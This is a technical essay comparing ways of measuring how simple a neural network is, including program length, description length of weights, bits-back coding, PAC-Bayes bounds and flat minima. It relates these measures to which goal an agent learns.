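# Weight description length, flat minima and basin volume compared with program length

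## Program length, codes and the space of weights

A neural network is usually considered simple if it takes few bits to pick out the network, or the function it computes, from the alternatives. Kolmogorov complexity, a general measure of this kind from 1960s theoretical computer science, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object or function on a chosen computer. A neural network's architecture fixes its arithmetic and the number of its weights, the values that training adjusts, so training cannot make the network a longer or shorter program. Researchers therefore compare the simplicity of trained networks using other quantities: the number of bits needed to state the weights, the flatness of the loss (the error that training reduces) around them, or the share of all weight settings that behave in the same way.

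The choice of measure matters because many functions fit the same training data but differ on other inputs, so a network's behaviour in new situations depends on which function training finds. The same applies to goals in AI safety, where an agent can learn to competently pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training (goal misgeneralisation). Arguments about which goal an agent will learn often rely on one goal being simpler than another, but a goal that is simpler by program length may not be simpler by a measure defined on weights.

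### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a string of ten thousand 1s. A short loop prints this string, and the only part of the loop that grows with the string is the number 10,000. Most strings can't be compressed this way, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in 2^k of the strings of a given length compress by more than k bits. The definition extends to functions, which is the version of interest for networks. The complexity of a function f is the length of the shortest program that, given an input and a required precision, outputs the value of f to that precision.

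The definition depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much it can vary between universal languages, which are those that can express any computation. For example, one can write a Java compiler in LISP, and putting it in front of any Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that depends on the two languages but not on x.

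The constant stops mattering as strings grow without limit, but it may matter a great deal for one particular string. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that a bare statement such as "K of this string is 40" means very little. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any string, however messy, has complexity 1 on some universal machine, because a designer can build the string into the machine. They regard such machines as pathological and assume that natural machines have short compilers for one another, but they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural" or an agreed machine to start from.

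Program length also yields a probability distribution. If a universal machine reads coin flips as its program, a particular program of k bits turns up with probability 2^−k. The probability that the machine prints x is therefore the sum of 2^−k over all the programs that print x. This distribution is called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it as a starting point for prediction. The sum works as a probability only if no valid program is the beginning of another. This condition, called prefix-free, keeps the total from exceeding one.

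### Why it does not transfer to a fixed network

None of this applies directly to a network with a fixed number of weights. The first problem is that K is uncomputable. If a program could compute K, a slightly longer program could take any number m and search for the smallest number whose complexity is at least m. That program and an encoding of m together take about 2 log2 m bits plus a constant, which is far less than m when m is large. The number would then have a description shorter than m bits, which contradicts its complexity being at least m. K can still be approximated from above. A file compressor such as gzip gives an upper bound, but in general nobody can tell how far that bound is from K.

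Then there is the matter of resources. The definition presupposes unlimited memory and charges nothing for running time, so a ten-line program that searches for a million years before it answers counts as very simple. An ordinary feedforward network does the same fixed amount of arithmetic on every input, and a function that needs more steps than its layers provide is out of its reach, however short the program. (Theorists have proved error bounds for induction over programs with a time limit, which narrows this gap.)

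The additive constant may be the most awkward obstacle. A network with a thousand 32-bit weights stores 32,000 bits, while a 100-kilobyte compiler takes up 800,000 bits. Two people who measured the complexity of the network's function in different languages could therefore disagree by 25 times the size of the network without contradicting the invariance theorem. A language model with billions of weights is much larger than the compiler, but the difference in complexity between two goals the model might have learned could still be much smaller than the compiler.

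Most systems of interest also contain no universal machine and receive no purely random programs, as *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes, although approximate versions of the theory do predict a bias towards simple outputs in real input-output maps. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) claim only a qualitative similarity between neural networks and the Solomonoff prior. A network cannot reproduce the prior, because networks are computable and the prior is not.

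### Probabilities as code lengths

Codes based on probability distributions are a more limited tool than program length, but they still work for networks. If a sender and a receiver agree in advance on a distribution, they can use a code in which an outcome of probability p takes −log2 p bits, rounded up. An outcome of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one more. No decodable code is shorter on average by more than a bit. Conversely, a code word of k bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−k. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that an object is "simple" only relative to a code, just as it is "probable" only relative to a distribution.

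The statistician Jorma Rissanen turned this into a method of choosing theories, the minimum description length principle (MDL). In its original two-part form, a message describes a theory and then gives the data in the code that the theory supplies, and the theory with the shortest total message is chosen. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (Grünwald, 2004) works through a case with nine candidate codes. Naming one of the nine takes log2 9, or about 3.2 bits. Let the nine stand for coins that land heads with probability 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and let the data be 100 tosses with 90 heads. The code for the 0.9 coin takes about 47 bits for the tosses, so the whole message is about 50 bits long, compared with 100 for a plain list of the results. With an infinite list of candidates, naming the k-th one can take about 2 log2 k + 1 bits, so candidates near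 the top of the list have shorter descriptions only because of their position.

MDL minimizes the combined length of the theory and the data encoded with it, which Mingard and colleagues stress is not the same as preferring short theories. A very short theory may compress the data so badly that the combined length is greater than for a longer theory. Practical MDL replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a code for theories that the user chooses, so the result depends on that choice.

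For a network, the first part of the message encodes the weights, which serve as the theory, and the second part holds whatever else the receiver needs to recover the correct labels. A code that uses 32 bits for each weight gives every setting of the same network's weights the same length, so the length of the first part cannot distinguish a simple setting from a complicated one.

### From volume to bits

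An architecture defines a parameter-function map, which turns each setting of the weights into an input-output function. This map is typically many-to-one, meaning that different settings can produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the function. A description of the function alone can therefore omit the bits that distinguish such settings.

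A toy network with 20 one-bit weights has 2^20 possible settings, and a uniform prior over weights makes them equally likely. If 2^15 of these settings compute the same function f, then f has a share of 2^15/2^20 = 1/32 and a description length of −log2(1/32) = 5 bits. A function g that only one setting computes has a share of 1/2^20 and a description length of 20 bits. Under this conversion, functions that occupy more of weight space have shorter descriptions. At most 32 functions can have descriptions as short as f's, since 32 functions with a share of 1/32 each would fill the space.

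A function whose weights take fewer bits to describe is also more likely to arise from random weights. Weights set by coin flips will produce f 32,768 times as often as g, and researchers have sampled random weights this way to see which functions real architectures produce most often. If f and g fit the training data equally well, a Bayesian who started from the uniform prior still prefers f by 32,768 to 1 after seeing the data. Whether stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds functions in roughly these proportions is a separate empirical question.

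The weights of real networks are closer to continuous numbers, and the prior over them is often Gaussian, so one adds up prior probability instead of counting settings as in the toy example. But any exact point in a continuous space has probability zero and would take infinitely many bits to specify. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the same problem for a coin of unknown bias. A smooth prior gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the bias is exactly 1, and no run of heads can raise it, but an interval near 1 has positive probability. In weight space, one likewise has to specify a neighbourhood and decide how much deviation to tolerate. Halving the permitted range adds one bit for each direction in which it is halved.

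### Unused code and the coding theorem

Programs show the same effect. Suppose a machine is given a tape of 20 random bits, and some 5-bit program makes it print x and halt. The machine never reads the other 15 bits, so all 2^15 tapes that begin with the program print x. Their share of all tapes is again 1/32, and −log₂ of that share is again 5 bits, the length of the program. Rathmanner and Hutter generalize this by assigning equal probability to all programs of some large length L. A program of k bits has 2^(L−k) padded versions, each with probability 2^−L, so their total probability is 2^−k. This gives the weighting of the Solomonoff prior without assuming a preference for short programs.

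In the forum post *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, Lucius Bushnaq asked whether short programs benefit twice in the Solomonoff prior, once from the explicit penalty on length and once from their many longer variants. A program of a thousand bits has nearly 2^1000 variants of two thousand bits that differ only in code that never runs. One commenter objected that a longer program can carry the same unused code, so the relative probability of short and long programs does not change. Another calculated that the length penalty makes the total contribution of the padded variants tiny. Both objections are correct, and there is no double counting. Bushnaq also observed, correctly, that a uniform prior over all programs below some enormous maximum length behaves almost exactly like the Solomonoff prior. Bushnaq took this as a sign that a uniform prior over the weights of a fixed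 network is consistent with the theory of program length.

What makes the agreement exact for programs is the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s. Banerjee (2026), in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, states it as

K(x) = −log2 m(x) + O(1),

where m(x) is the Solomonoff prior of x and O(1) stands for a constant independent of x. One half is immediate. The shortest program for x alone contributes 2^−K(x) to the sum, so m(x) cannot be smaller than that. The other half is the surprising one: if x has many programs, it must also have a short one. Banerjee gives the key step, that k programs of n bits for x guarantee a program of about n − log2 k bits. A count shows why. At most 2^n/k different strings can have that many programs of n bits, so a number of n − log2 k bits is enough to point to x in a list of them, and a universal machine can generate the list by running all the programs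 in parallel. (The full proof takes more care with the overhead.) The match holds for programs that halt. For machines that go on printing indefinitely the gap can exceed any constant, a result of Péter Gács that Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, sets beside the theorem.

Only the surprising half of this carries over to networks, that a function with a large share of weight space always has a fairly short program. Given a description of the architecture and the prior, a program can list every function the toy network computes, work out the shares, and build the code that assigns 5 bits to f. K(f) is therefore at most 5 bits plus the length of a description of the architecture, the prior and the decoding procedure. The converse, that a function with a short program has a large share, is trivial for a universal machine but fails for networks. A network with a single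 layer of weights cannot compute exclusive-or (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) at any setting, so the function has a share of zero and an infinite code length, though its program takes only a few characters. The padding argument works for a universal machine because the machine stops at the end of the program and leaves the remaining bits free. A network has no such stopping point, and how many weights a simple function leaves free depends on the architecture, so Bushnaq's harmony needs a separate argument here for each kind of network.

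### What Solomonoff induction justifies

Resemblance to the Solomonoff prior may not in itself be a recommendation. Solomonoff induction starts from that prior and updates it on the data by Bayes' rule. Some advocates present it as a solution to the problem of induction and as the ideal that machine learning approaches. Sterkenburg accepts that it has a remarkable property: with probability one, its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. But this property comes from giving every candidate some positive weight and does not depend on giving simple candidates more, so Sterkenburg finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds.

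No usable method can share the property either. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A trained network is a computable predictor, so there are regular sequences that it will never learn to predict. Sterkenburg also argues that "approximates Solomonoff induction" is an empty description, because any computable method fits it for some choice of universal machine and resource limits. One could reply with Rathmanner and Hutter's appeal to natural machines, but Sterkenburg answers that the argument for a particular machine has to come from outside the theory, and that it then looks much like an argument for a particular bias.

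Mingard and colleagues found that randomly sampled weights produce functions with short descriptions under Lempel-Ziv, a common compression method, far more often than other functions. Sterkenburg does not dispute the finding but objects to treating it as evidence of a universal simplicity prior, when the useful question is which kinds of data suit this particular bias. That seems right, and it applies to goals too. We cannot tell which of two goals a network will learn just from its prior's resemblance to Solomonoff's.

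### Questions for any measure on weights

A number of bits assigned to a network means little unless one knows whether it applies to a single weight vector, a region of weight space or a function. In the toy network, every individual setting of the weights takes 20 bits to specify, including each setting that computes f. The function f takes 5 bits. If the 32,768 settings that compute f fall into eight separate clusters of 4,096, each cluster takes 8 bits. Someone who explored around one trained network without knowing of the other seven clusters would arrive at 8 bits.

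The size of a region depends on the tolerance and the inputs used to decide whether two weight settings behave alike. A tight tolerance shrinks the region and lengthens the description, while a loose one groups different functions together. For goals, the choice of inputs matters more. A measure based only on behaviour on the training data puts an intended goal and a rival that coincided with it throughout training in the same region, and so gives them the same score. Distinguishing them requires inputs on which they lead to different actions.

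Rewriting a network's weights can change their description length without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a weight w lies between 0 and 1 and the network behaves identically whenever w is below 0.01. A uniform prior gives that range a probability of 1 per cent, which corresponds to about 6.6 bits. If the network instead stores the square root of w and squares it before use, the same range runs from 0 to 0.1. A uniform prior over the stored number gives it 10 per cent, or about 3.3 bits, although the network computes the same function. Rathmanner and Hutter use the square root to show that uniform priors over continuous quantities depend on how the quantity is written down. They add that the universal prior over programs approximately avoids this problem because it gives weight to individual hypotheses and is not a density over a continuum.

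## Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights and bits-back coding

An exact point in weight space takes infinitely many bits to specify, so a finite code can specify the weights only approximately. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp proposed adding random noise to every weight and learning the amount of noise during training. They wanted to prevent overfitting on small datasets, and they used MDL to determine how many bits each weight adds to the description.

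### The sender and the receiver

The sender has the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, while the receiver has only the inputs. They agree on an architecture in advance. The sender trains the network and transmits a two-part MDL message, first the weights and then the network's error on each training case. The receiver runs the network on the inputs and adds the errors to recover the correct outputs exactly.

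Sending exact weights can take more bits than it saves. Hinton and van Camp's experiment used a network with 521 weights and a training set of 105 cases, each with a single number as its output. At 32 bits per weight, the weights take 16,672 bits, or about 159 bits for each output the receiver needs.

The sender can save bits by rounding each weight to a tolerance t and coding it with a Gaussian prior of density P. A weight w then takes −log2 t − log2 P(w) bits. The second term grows with the square of w, so minimizing the total amounts to weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. But Hinton and van Camp call using the same tolerance for every weight "a terrible waste of bits", because t has to be fine enough for the most sensitive weight and the others may not need that precision.

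### How the receiver recovers the random bits

Hinton and van Camp instead give each weight a Gaussian distribution Q with its own mean and standard deviation (the noise width), and training adjusts both. The network has to perform well with weights drawn at random from these distributions. A weight can have wide noise only if the errors stay small when it varies. Later work on flat minima measures this property directly.

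At first sight noise makes the message longer, because the sender still has to transmit some precise value for each weight. The saving comes from the randomness used to pick that value:

1. The sender takes a string of random bits, which can be a second message in compressed form, and uses it to draw a precise value for each weight from Q.
2. The sender transmits these values in the code for the prior, at −log2 t − log2 P(w) bits per weight.
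3. The sender transmits the errors that the network makes with these values.
4. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs and now has the whole training set.
5. The receiver runs the same learning algorithm on it and arrives at the same Q for every weight.
6. From Q and the value drawn, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used. There are −log2 t − log2 Q(w) of them per weight.

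The receiver gets these random bits as well as the outputs, so they do not count towards the network's description length. Subtracting them cancels t and leaves log2 Q(w)/P(w). Its average over Q is the KL divergence KL(Q‖P), the expected number of extra bits needed to code samples from Q with a code built for P. In *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, Honkela and Valpola (2004) trace the scheme to a 1990 paper by Wallace and credit Hinton and van Camp with the name "bits-back".

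Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training gives a weight a mean of 0.5 and a noise width of 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.001, the sender sends 11.48 bits on average and the receiver recovers 8.69, so the weight's net description length is 2.79 bits. Reducing the tolerance to 0.0001 adds 3.32 bits to both figures, so the difference stays at 2.79.

For two Gaussians the divergence has an exact formula, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

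KL(Q‖P) = ln(σ_P/σ_Q) + [σ_Q² − σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²] / (2σ_P²)

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. The weight above takes ln 10 + (0.01 − 1 + 0.25)/2 = 1.933 nats, or 2.79 bits. If the network still works with a noise width of 0.5, the weight takes only ln 2 + (0.25 − 1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.443 nats, or 0.64 bits. If the width has to be 0.01, it takes 6.10 bits. A weight that can follow the prior distribution takes no bits, like the free bits in the toy network. Wider noise also makes the errors larger, so they take more bits to send, and training minimizes the total for weights and errors.

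### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tried the method on one task, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. They trained on only 105 molecules, because limiting the information in the weights should help most when the training set is small, and tested on 420 others. The network had four hidden units. The prior was a mixture of five Gaussians that training could move and reshape, so that the weights could form clusters and take few bits to encode.

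Hinton and van Camp divided the squared error on the test set by the error from always guessing the mean answer, so a score of 1 is no better than guessing the mean.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Same network, exact weights, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Weight decay, tuned on training data | 0.317 |
| Weight decay raised gradually, tuned on test data | 0.291 |
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
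| Linear regression with a penalty tuned on test data | 0.291 |
| Noisy weights, shortest code of five runs | 0.286 |

Limiting the information in the weights clearly helped. The method only slightly outperformed a penalized linear model, though that model was unfairly tuned on the test data. Hinton and van Camp called the results preliminary.

When Hinton and van Camp counted the full description length of the weights from the start, training made all the weights equal and negative, and the network used its output bias to predict the mean answer every time. To avoid this, they began by counting 5 per cent of that length and raised the percentage in steps. Yet the useless solution, with a relative error of about 1.0, had the shortest total description of any they found. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing weights.

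The second explanation seems at least as likely. Equal weights take almost no bits to encode under a prior that can shift to match them, and Hinton and van Camp did not count the bits needed to state the adapted prior. The code may also have assigned the useful network more bits than it needed.

### An upper bound with two choices in it

Honkela and Valpola show how such overcharging arises. The total message length equals

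−log p(data) + KL(Q‖posterior),

where p(data) is the probability of the training outputs averaged over the prior, and the posterior is the prior reweighted by how well each setting fits the data. The first term is the Bayesian code length, which depends on the architecture and the prior. The second term is never negative, and it vanishes only when Q is the exact posterior. Bits-back coding with any other Q therefore gives an upper bound on the Bayesian code length.

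Independent noise on each weight can make the bound quite loose. Suppose a network depends on two weights only through their sum, and each weight has a N(0,1) prior. Let the posterior confine the sum, divided by √2, to a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero and leave the difference as it was under the prior. A Gaussian with correlated weights can match this posterior and needs 2.61 bits. Independent noise can't represent the correlation, so both weights need a standard deviation of 0.1, and the total doubles to 5.22 bits. David MacKay had told Hinton and van Camp that such correlations are significant in networks trained the ordinary way. They hoped that training with noise would steer the network towards weights whose noise really was independent.

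A single Gaussian cloud also leaves out the copies of a network made by reordering its hidden units. Four hidden units have 24 orderings, so a cloud around only one ordering can overstate the function's description length by log2 24, or about 4.6 bits. Honkela and Valpola consider this omission an advantage for comparing models, because the exact calculation can favor a model for copies that nobody uses.

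The choice of prior can matter far more. The weight that took 2.79 bits, with mean 0.5 and noise width 0.1, takes about 73 bits if the prior has a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1.

A short message implies a fairly short program, as a large share of weight space does, but the converse is false. For example, if a network has 1,000 weights that must all equal 0.5, with a noise width of 0.01, a program can store the number once and repeat it, whereas the N(0,1) code needs about 6,100 bits. A mixture prior that moves to 0.5 removes most of those bits, and a later code for Transformers takes the idea of an adaptive prior much further. But weights that follow a less obvious formula still need many bits under any prior that treats them as independent draws.

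### Codes that learn as they go

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how well such codes work on two image classification datasets, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes). The sender and receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. They compared the noisy-weight code, which they call variational, with a prequential code, which transmits no weights.

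In the prequential code, the sender transmits a first block of labels without any model. Both parties then train identical networks on that block, using the same random seed. The sender codes the next block with the trained network's predictions, both parties retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. If the network generalizes well from few examples, the later blocks take few bits to send.

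| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| 32-bit weights, errors not counted | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The length of the variational code does reflect learning. On MNIST with the true labels, the code took 24.1 kilobits according to the paper's text, and about half of its length was information in the weights. With random labels, which a network can memorize under ordinary training, the weights held no information and the code became as long as one without a model.

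The variational code was two to five times as long as the prequential code. If the prediction at each step came from an exact Bayesian average over networks, the probabilities would multiply to p(data), and the prequential code would be as long as the Bayesian code. So either the variational code is much longer than the Bayesian code, or ordinary training predicts better than the Bayesian average does. Blier and Ollivier considered both explanations. The variational code may be too long because their optimization of Q was imperfect or because independent Gaussians fit the posterior badly. The Bayesian code may also be long itself. They doubted that the prior was the cause, because several other priors gave similar results, and they left the question open.

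The two codes also did best with different networks: the variational code with small ones, and the prequential code with deep ones that used standard training aids such as dropout. On CIFAR-10, the best network for the prequential code classified 93 per cent of test images correctly, against less than 70 per cent for the best network for the variational code. Part of the gap between the codes therefore comes from differences in which networks each method can train.

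Blier and Ollivier interpreted the prequential length minus the final network's loss on the same labels as the information in the network's weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. On average, the difference is at least the description length of the weights when the prior is the distribution of weights that training produces as the labels vary. Under this prior, a network is simple if training often finds it, whether or not it fills a large share of a Gaussian prior.

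The proof assumes that the trained network gives its training labels at least as much probability as someone could assign them from the weights, the inputs and the training procedure. Nobody can check this directly, and it seems doubtful for high-precision weights. Two sets of labels will rarely lead to exactly the same millions of numbers, so someone could infer the labels from the weights with near certainty. The measurements do not depend on the proof, though. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, while a direct estimate of the information in the weights correlated at 0.25 at best.

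### PAC-Bayes bounds

The KL term also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). One chooses a prior before seeing the data. For a single network with a code of L bits under that prior, n independent examples and an error between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

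true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With a 91-bit code and 792 examples, the upper bound on the error for new examples is about 20 percentage points above the training error, at 95 per cent confidence. With 300,000 examples, the same code gives a gap of about one point. For a network with noisy weights, KL(Q‖P) replaces the code-length term L ln 2 in the bound, and there is a small extra term.

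For a long time these bounds were vacuous for neural networks, meaning they guaranteed nothing better than guessing. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained an early non-vacuous bound in 2017, for a small network with random weights on MNIST. They chose Q by minimizing the bound, which is close to Hinton and van Camp's procedure. Later work mostly compresses a network and counts the bits of the compressed file. According to the 2025 paper, such a bound applies to the compressed network and may not hold for the original.

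The first bounds for language models, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), show why the warning matters, because the compressed GPT-2 model behind them produced strings of words with no grammar. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) could use much larger files because they counted tokens (words or parts of words), rather than whole documents, as data points. For LLaMA2-7B, stored at 2 bits per weight, they bounded the loss at 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The guarantee covers new next tokens in contexts from the data, not new contexts. The 70-billion-weight version had a worse bound, 6.39 bits per token, because its file was larger.

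In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues studied models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. In a typical case, their bound adds about 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of about 2, while guessing gives a loss of about 11. A prequential estimate suggested that the information in the weights grows only as the square root of the number of weights, but it did not provide an actual code for the model.

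*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to transmit a trained student network. The student generates candidate training batches from its own predictions, using a random seed that the receiver shares. A teacher network trained on real data selects a batch, and the sender transmits only its index. The receiver regenerates the batch and trains an identical student on it. Each step takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student because, as in bits-back coding, it doesn't matter which random sample is sent.

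At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes under this scheme. The bounds for billion-weight models were better than those from 4-bit storage, even assuming that 4-bit storage does not make the model worse. The code describes the student, not the teacher. Actual encoding would be impossibly slow, so Qiu and colleagues only calculate the code's length.

Fine-tuned models allow much tighter bounds, because only the change from a fixed base model has to be encoded. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, then transferred the skill to a student model with very few trainable parameters. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model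 Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) derived bounds for models that judge whether another model's output is safe. On their largest dataset, the most compressed judges had a guaranteed error rate of at most 17 to 23 per cent, while standard fine-tuning gave a vacuous bound of 100 per cent.

All these guarantees concern data drawn from the training distribution, so an agent that pursues the wrong goal but acts correctly throughout that distribution can have an excellent bound.

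### Short codes are scarce in any language

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) against treating a tight bound as evidence that networks prefer short programs. The proofs work because there are few short codes, so anyone who finds a good rule with a short code has searched a small set, whatever the rules in that set are like. Lotfi and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues both describe their prior as Solomonoff's, which makes the mistaken inference easier to draw.

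Shalizi's example numbers all possible classification rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to n, the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, that leaves 168 rules. A rule with a true error rate of at least 1 per cent gets all 1,000 examples right with probability at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The chance that at least one such rule among the 168 gets them all right is at most about 0.7 per cent. So if one of the rules fits all the data, we can be confident that it is at least 99 per cent accurate, even though most of these rules are enormous programs.

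The example needs repair because "run rule number m^(m^m)" is itself a short program. Suppose instead that someone draws 168 random tables before seeing the data, each with a yes or no for each of a million possible inputs. Almost none of them has a program much shorter than a million bits, yet each has a code of 7.4 bits in the language that lists them, and the same bound applies. A random table would almost never fit real data. When a rule with a short code does fit, that is evidence that the language suits the data, and many languages other than program length could suit it.

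Philosophers have continued the argument. Daniel Herrmann proposed "anti-Occam" learning algorithms in 2020, and Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis replied in 2025 that these are ill-defined. Shalizi thinks they are well-defined but, like the original Occam algorithms, depend on how one represents the rules.

The shortest code that Lamb and colleagues describe is a real example of a specially built language. It adjusts an 8-billion-weight model using one 2-bit number for each of 32 layers and one shared 16-bit scale, 80 bits in total. The decoder already contains the frozen model, which would take about 128 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. The 80 bits measure only how far the judge departs from that model along a few directions fixed in advance. This language cannot encode a change in behaviour that requires other directions, even if a short program could describe it.

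## Flat minimum search and the rescaling objection

Hinton and van Camp added noise during training to learn how precisely each weight had to be stated. In their 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber instead calculated the required precision from the network's derivatives and trained the network to need as little precision as possible. Later work usually cites their longer journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), which defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant.

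### The box of acceptable weights

The method starts from a tolerable level of training error. Around a weight vector that meets this level, imagine a box with one edge along each weight's axis, such that every weight vector inside the box meets it too. If Δ_i is half the length of the edge for weight i, the number of bits needed to describe the weights is

B = −Σ log2 Δ_i

A weight that can move by 1/2 in either direction takes 1 bit, while a weight that can move by only 1/1,024 takes 10.

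Unlike Hinton and van Camp's codes, B adds no bits for a weight being improbable under a prior, so a weight of 1,000 takes no more bits than a weight of 1 if both need the same precision. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber considered this an advantage because nobody has to choose a good prior over weights.

Finding the largest box exactly would be impractical. They therefore treated the output's response to small weight changes as linear and gave every weight an equal share of the permitted change. For a network with W weights and a single output o that may change by at most c, this gives

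Δ_i = c / (W |∂o/∂w_i|)

The algorithm minimizes the squared error plus λB, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can alter only one part of B, the sum of log2 |∂o/∂w_i|, so the penalty reduces the output's sensitivity to each weight. Because of the logarithm, reducing a sensitivity from 0.01 to 0.001 saves as many bits as reducing it from 10 to 1. Training can therefore lower B by making the output even less sensitive to weights that already have little effect on it. The gradient of B involves second derivatives, but computing it takes time proportional to W, as ordinary training does.

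In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's first experiment, networks classified points by whether the x-coordinate was positive. The researchers flipped 5 per cent of the labels and blurred the coordinates, so no method could achieve an error rate below 9.27 per cent. They trained ten pairs of networks on 200 points. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, but only one was trained with the penalty. On 120,000 test points, the error rate averaged 1.22 percentage points above the minimum without the penalty and 0.08 with it. The penalty left only one hidden unit active, with a weight of 30 or −30 from the x-coordinate.

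This network is simple by both flatness and program length, since it computes little more than whether x is positive. It would not be simple under a code with a fixed N(0,1) prior, which would need about 650 bits for the size of that one weight.

The other experiments are less informative. In recurrent networks with two hidden units, flat minimum search switched off the unnecessary unit, whereas conventional training used both. The method predicted the German stock index up to 63 per cent better than the best of three alternatives, but the test sets had at most 100 cases and one training set had only 24.

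### One function, two sharpness scores

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that one can change the flatness of a minimum without changing the function the network computes. Their argument uses the rectifier, relu(z) = max(z, 0), which is very common in neural networks. Multiplying a rectifier unit's incoming weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change.

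A network with two weights shows the effect. Let f(x) = w2 relu(w1 x), fitted to the single data point x = 1, y = 1 with half the squared error as the loss. The settings (w1, w2) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute relu(x) and have zero loss. At any setting with positive weights and w1w2 = 1, the Hessian has w2² and w1² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 0 and w1² + w2². The largest eigenvalue, a standard measure of sharpness, is therefore 2 at (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and about a million at (1000, 0.001).

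Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of a rectifier network with a non-zero Hessian has equivalent minima whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deep networks, rescaling can often raise most of the non-zero eigenvalues together. They also considered a measure based on the worst loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Shrinking one layer's weights enough, and enlarging the next layer's to compensate, brings the point where the shrunken layer is all zeros within that distance. The network outputs a constant at that point, so the worst loss is at least the loss of a constant output.

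The rescaling objection also applies to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box. If a unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one leaves the function unchanged. Ten edges of the box double and one halves, so B falls by 9 bits. Repeating the step lowers B without limit. B stays the same in the two-weight example only because the unit has as many incoming weights as outgoing ones.

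A function has one Kolmogorov complexity, but the pointwise sharpness of a network that computes relu(x) can be 2, 100.01 or a million, depending on how its weights store the function. Pointwise flatness is therefore a property of the weight vector, and by itself it cannot agree with program length or any other measure of functions. Given two networks with different goals, one can always rescale either network until it is the sharper of the two.

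Flatness may still be useful in practice. If training always ended near balanced settings such as (1, 1), the sharpness there could reflect something about the function. But the explanation would then depend on the training method as well as the shape of the loss.

### Measures that rescaling leaves unchanged

An obvious reply is to change the measure of sharpness. Adaptive sharpness moves each weight in proportion to its size, so a weight of 10 moves a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the two-weight example, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights involved. At both settings, all four entries become 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 2.

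The score now depends only on the function the network computes, but it still does not track program length. If the data point is x = 1, y = β, the network learns the slope β = w1w2, and its adaptive sharpness is 2β². The sharpness is 2 for a slope of 1, two million for a slope of 1,000, and about 1.07 for a slope of 0.7318295. The last slope has the lowest sharpness, but a program needs more characters to state it than to state 1 or 1,000.

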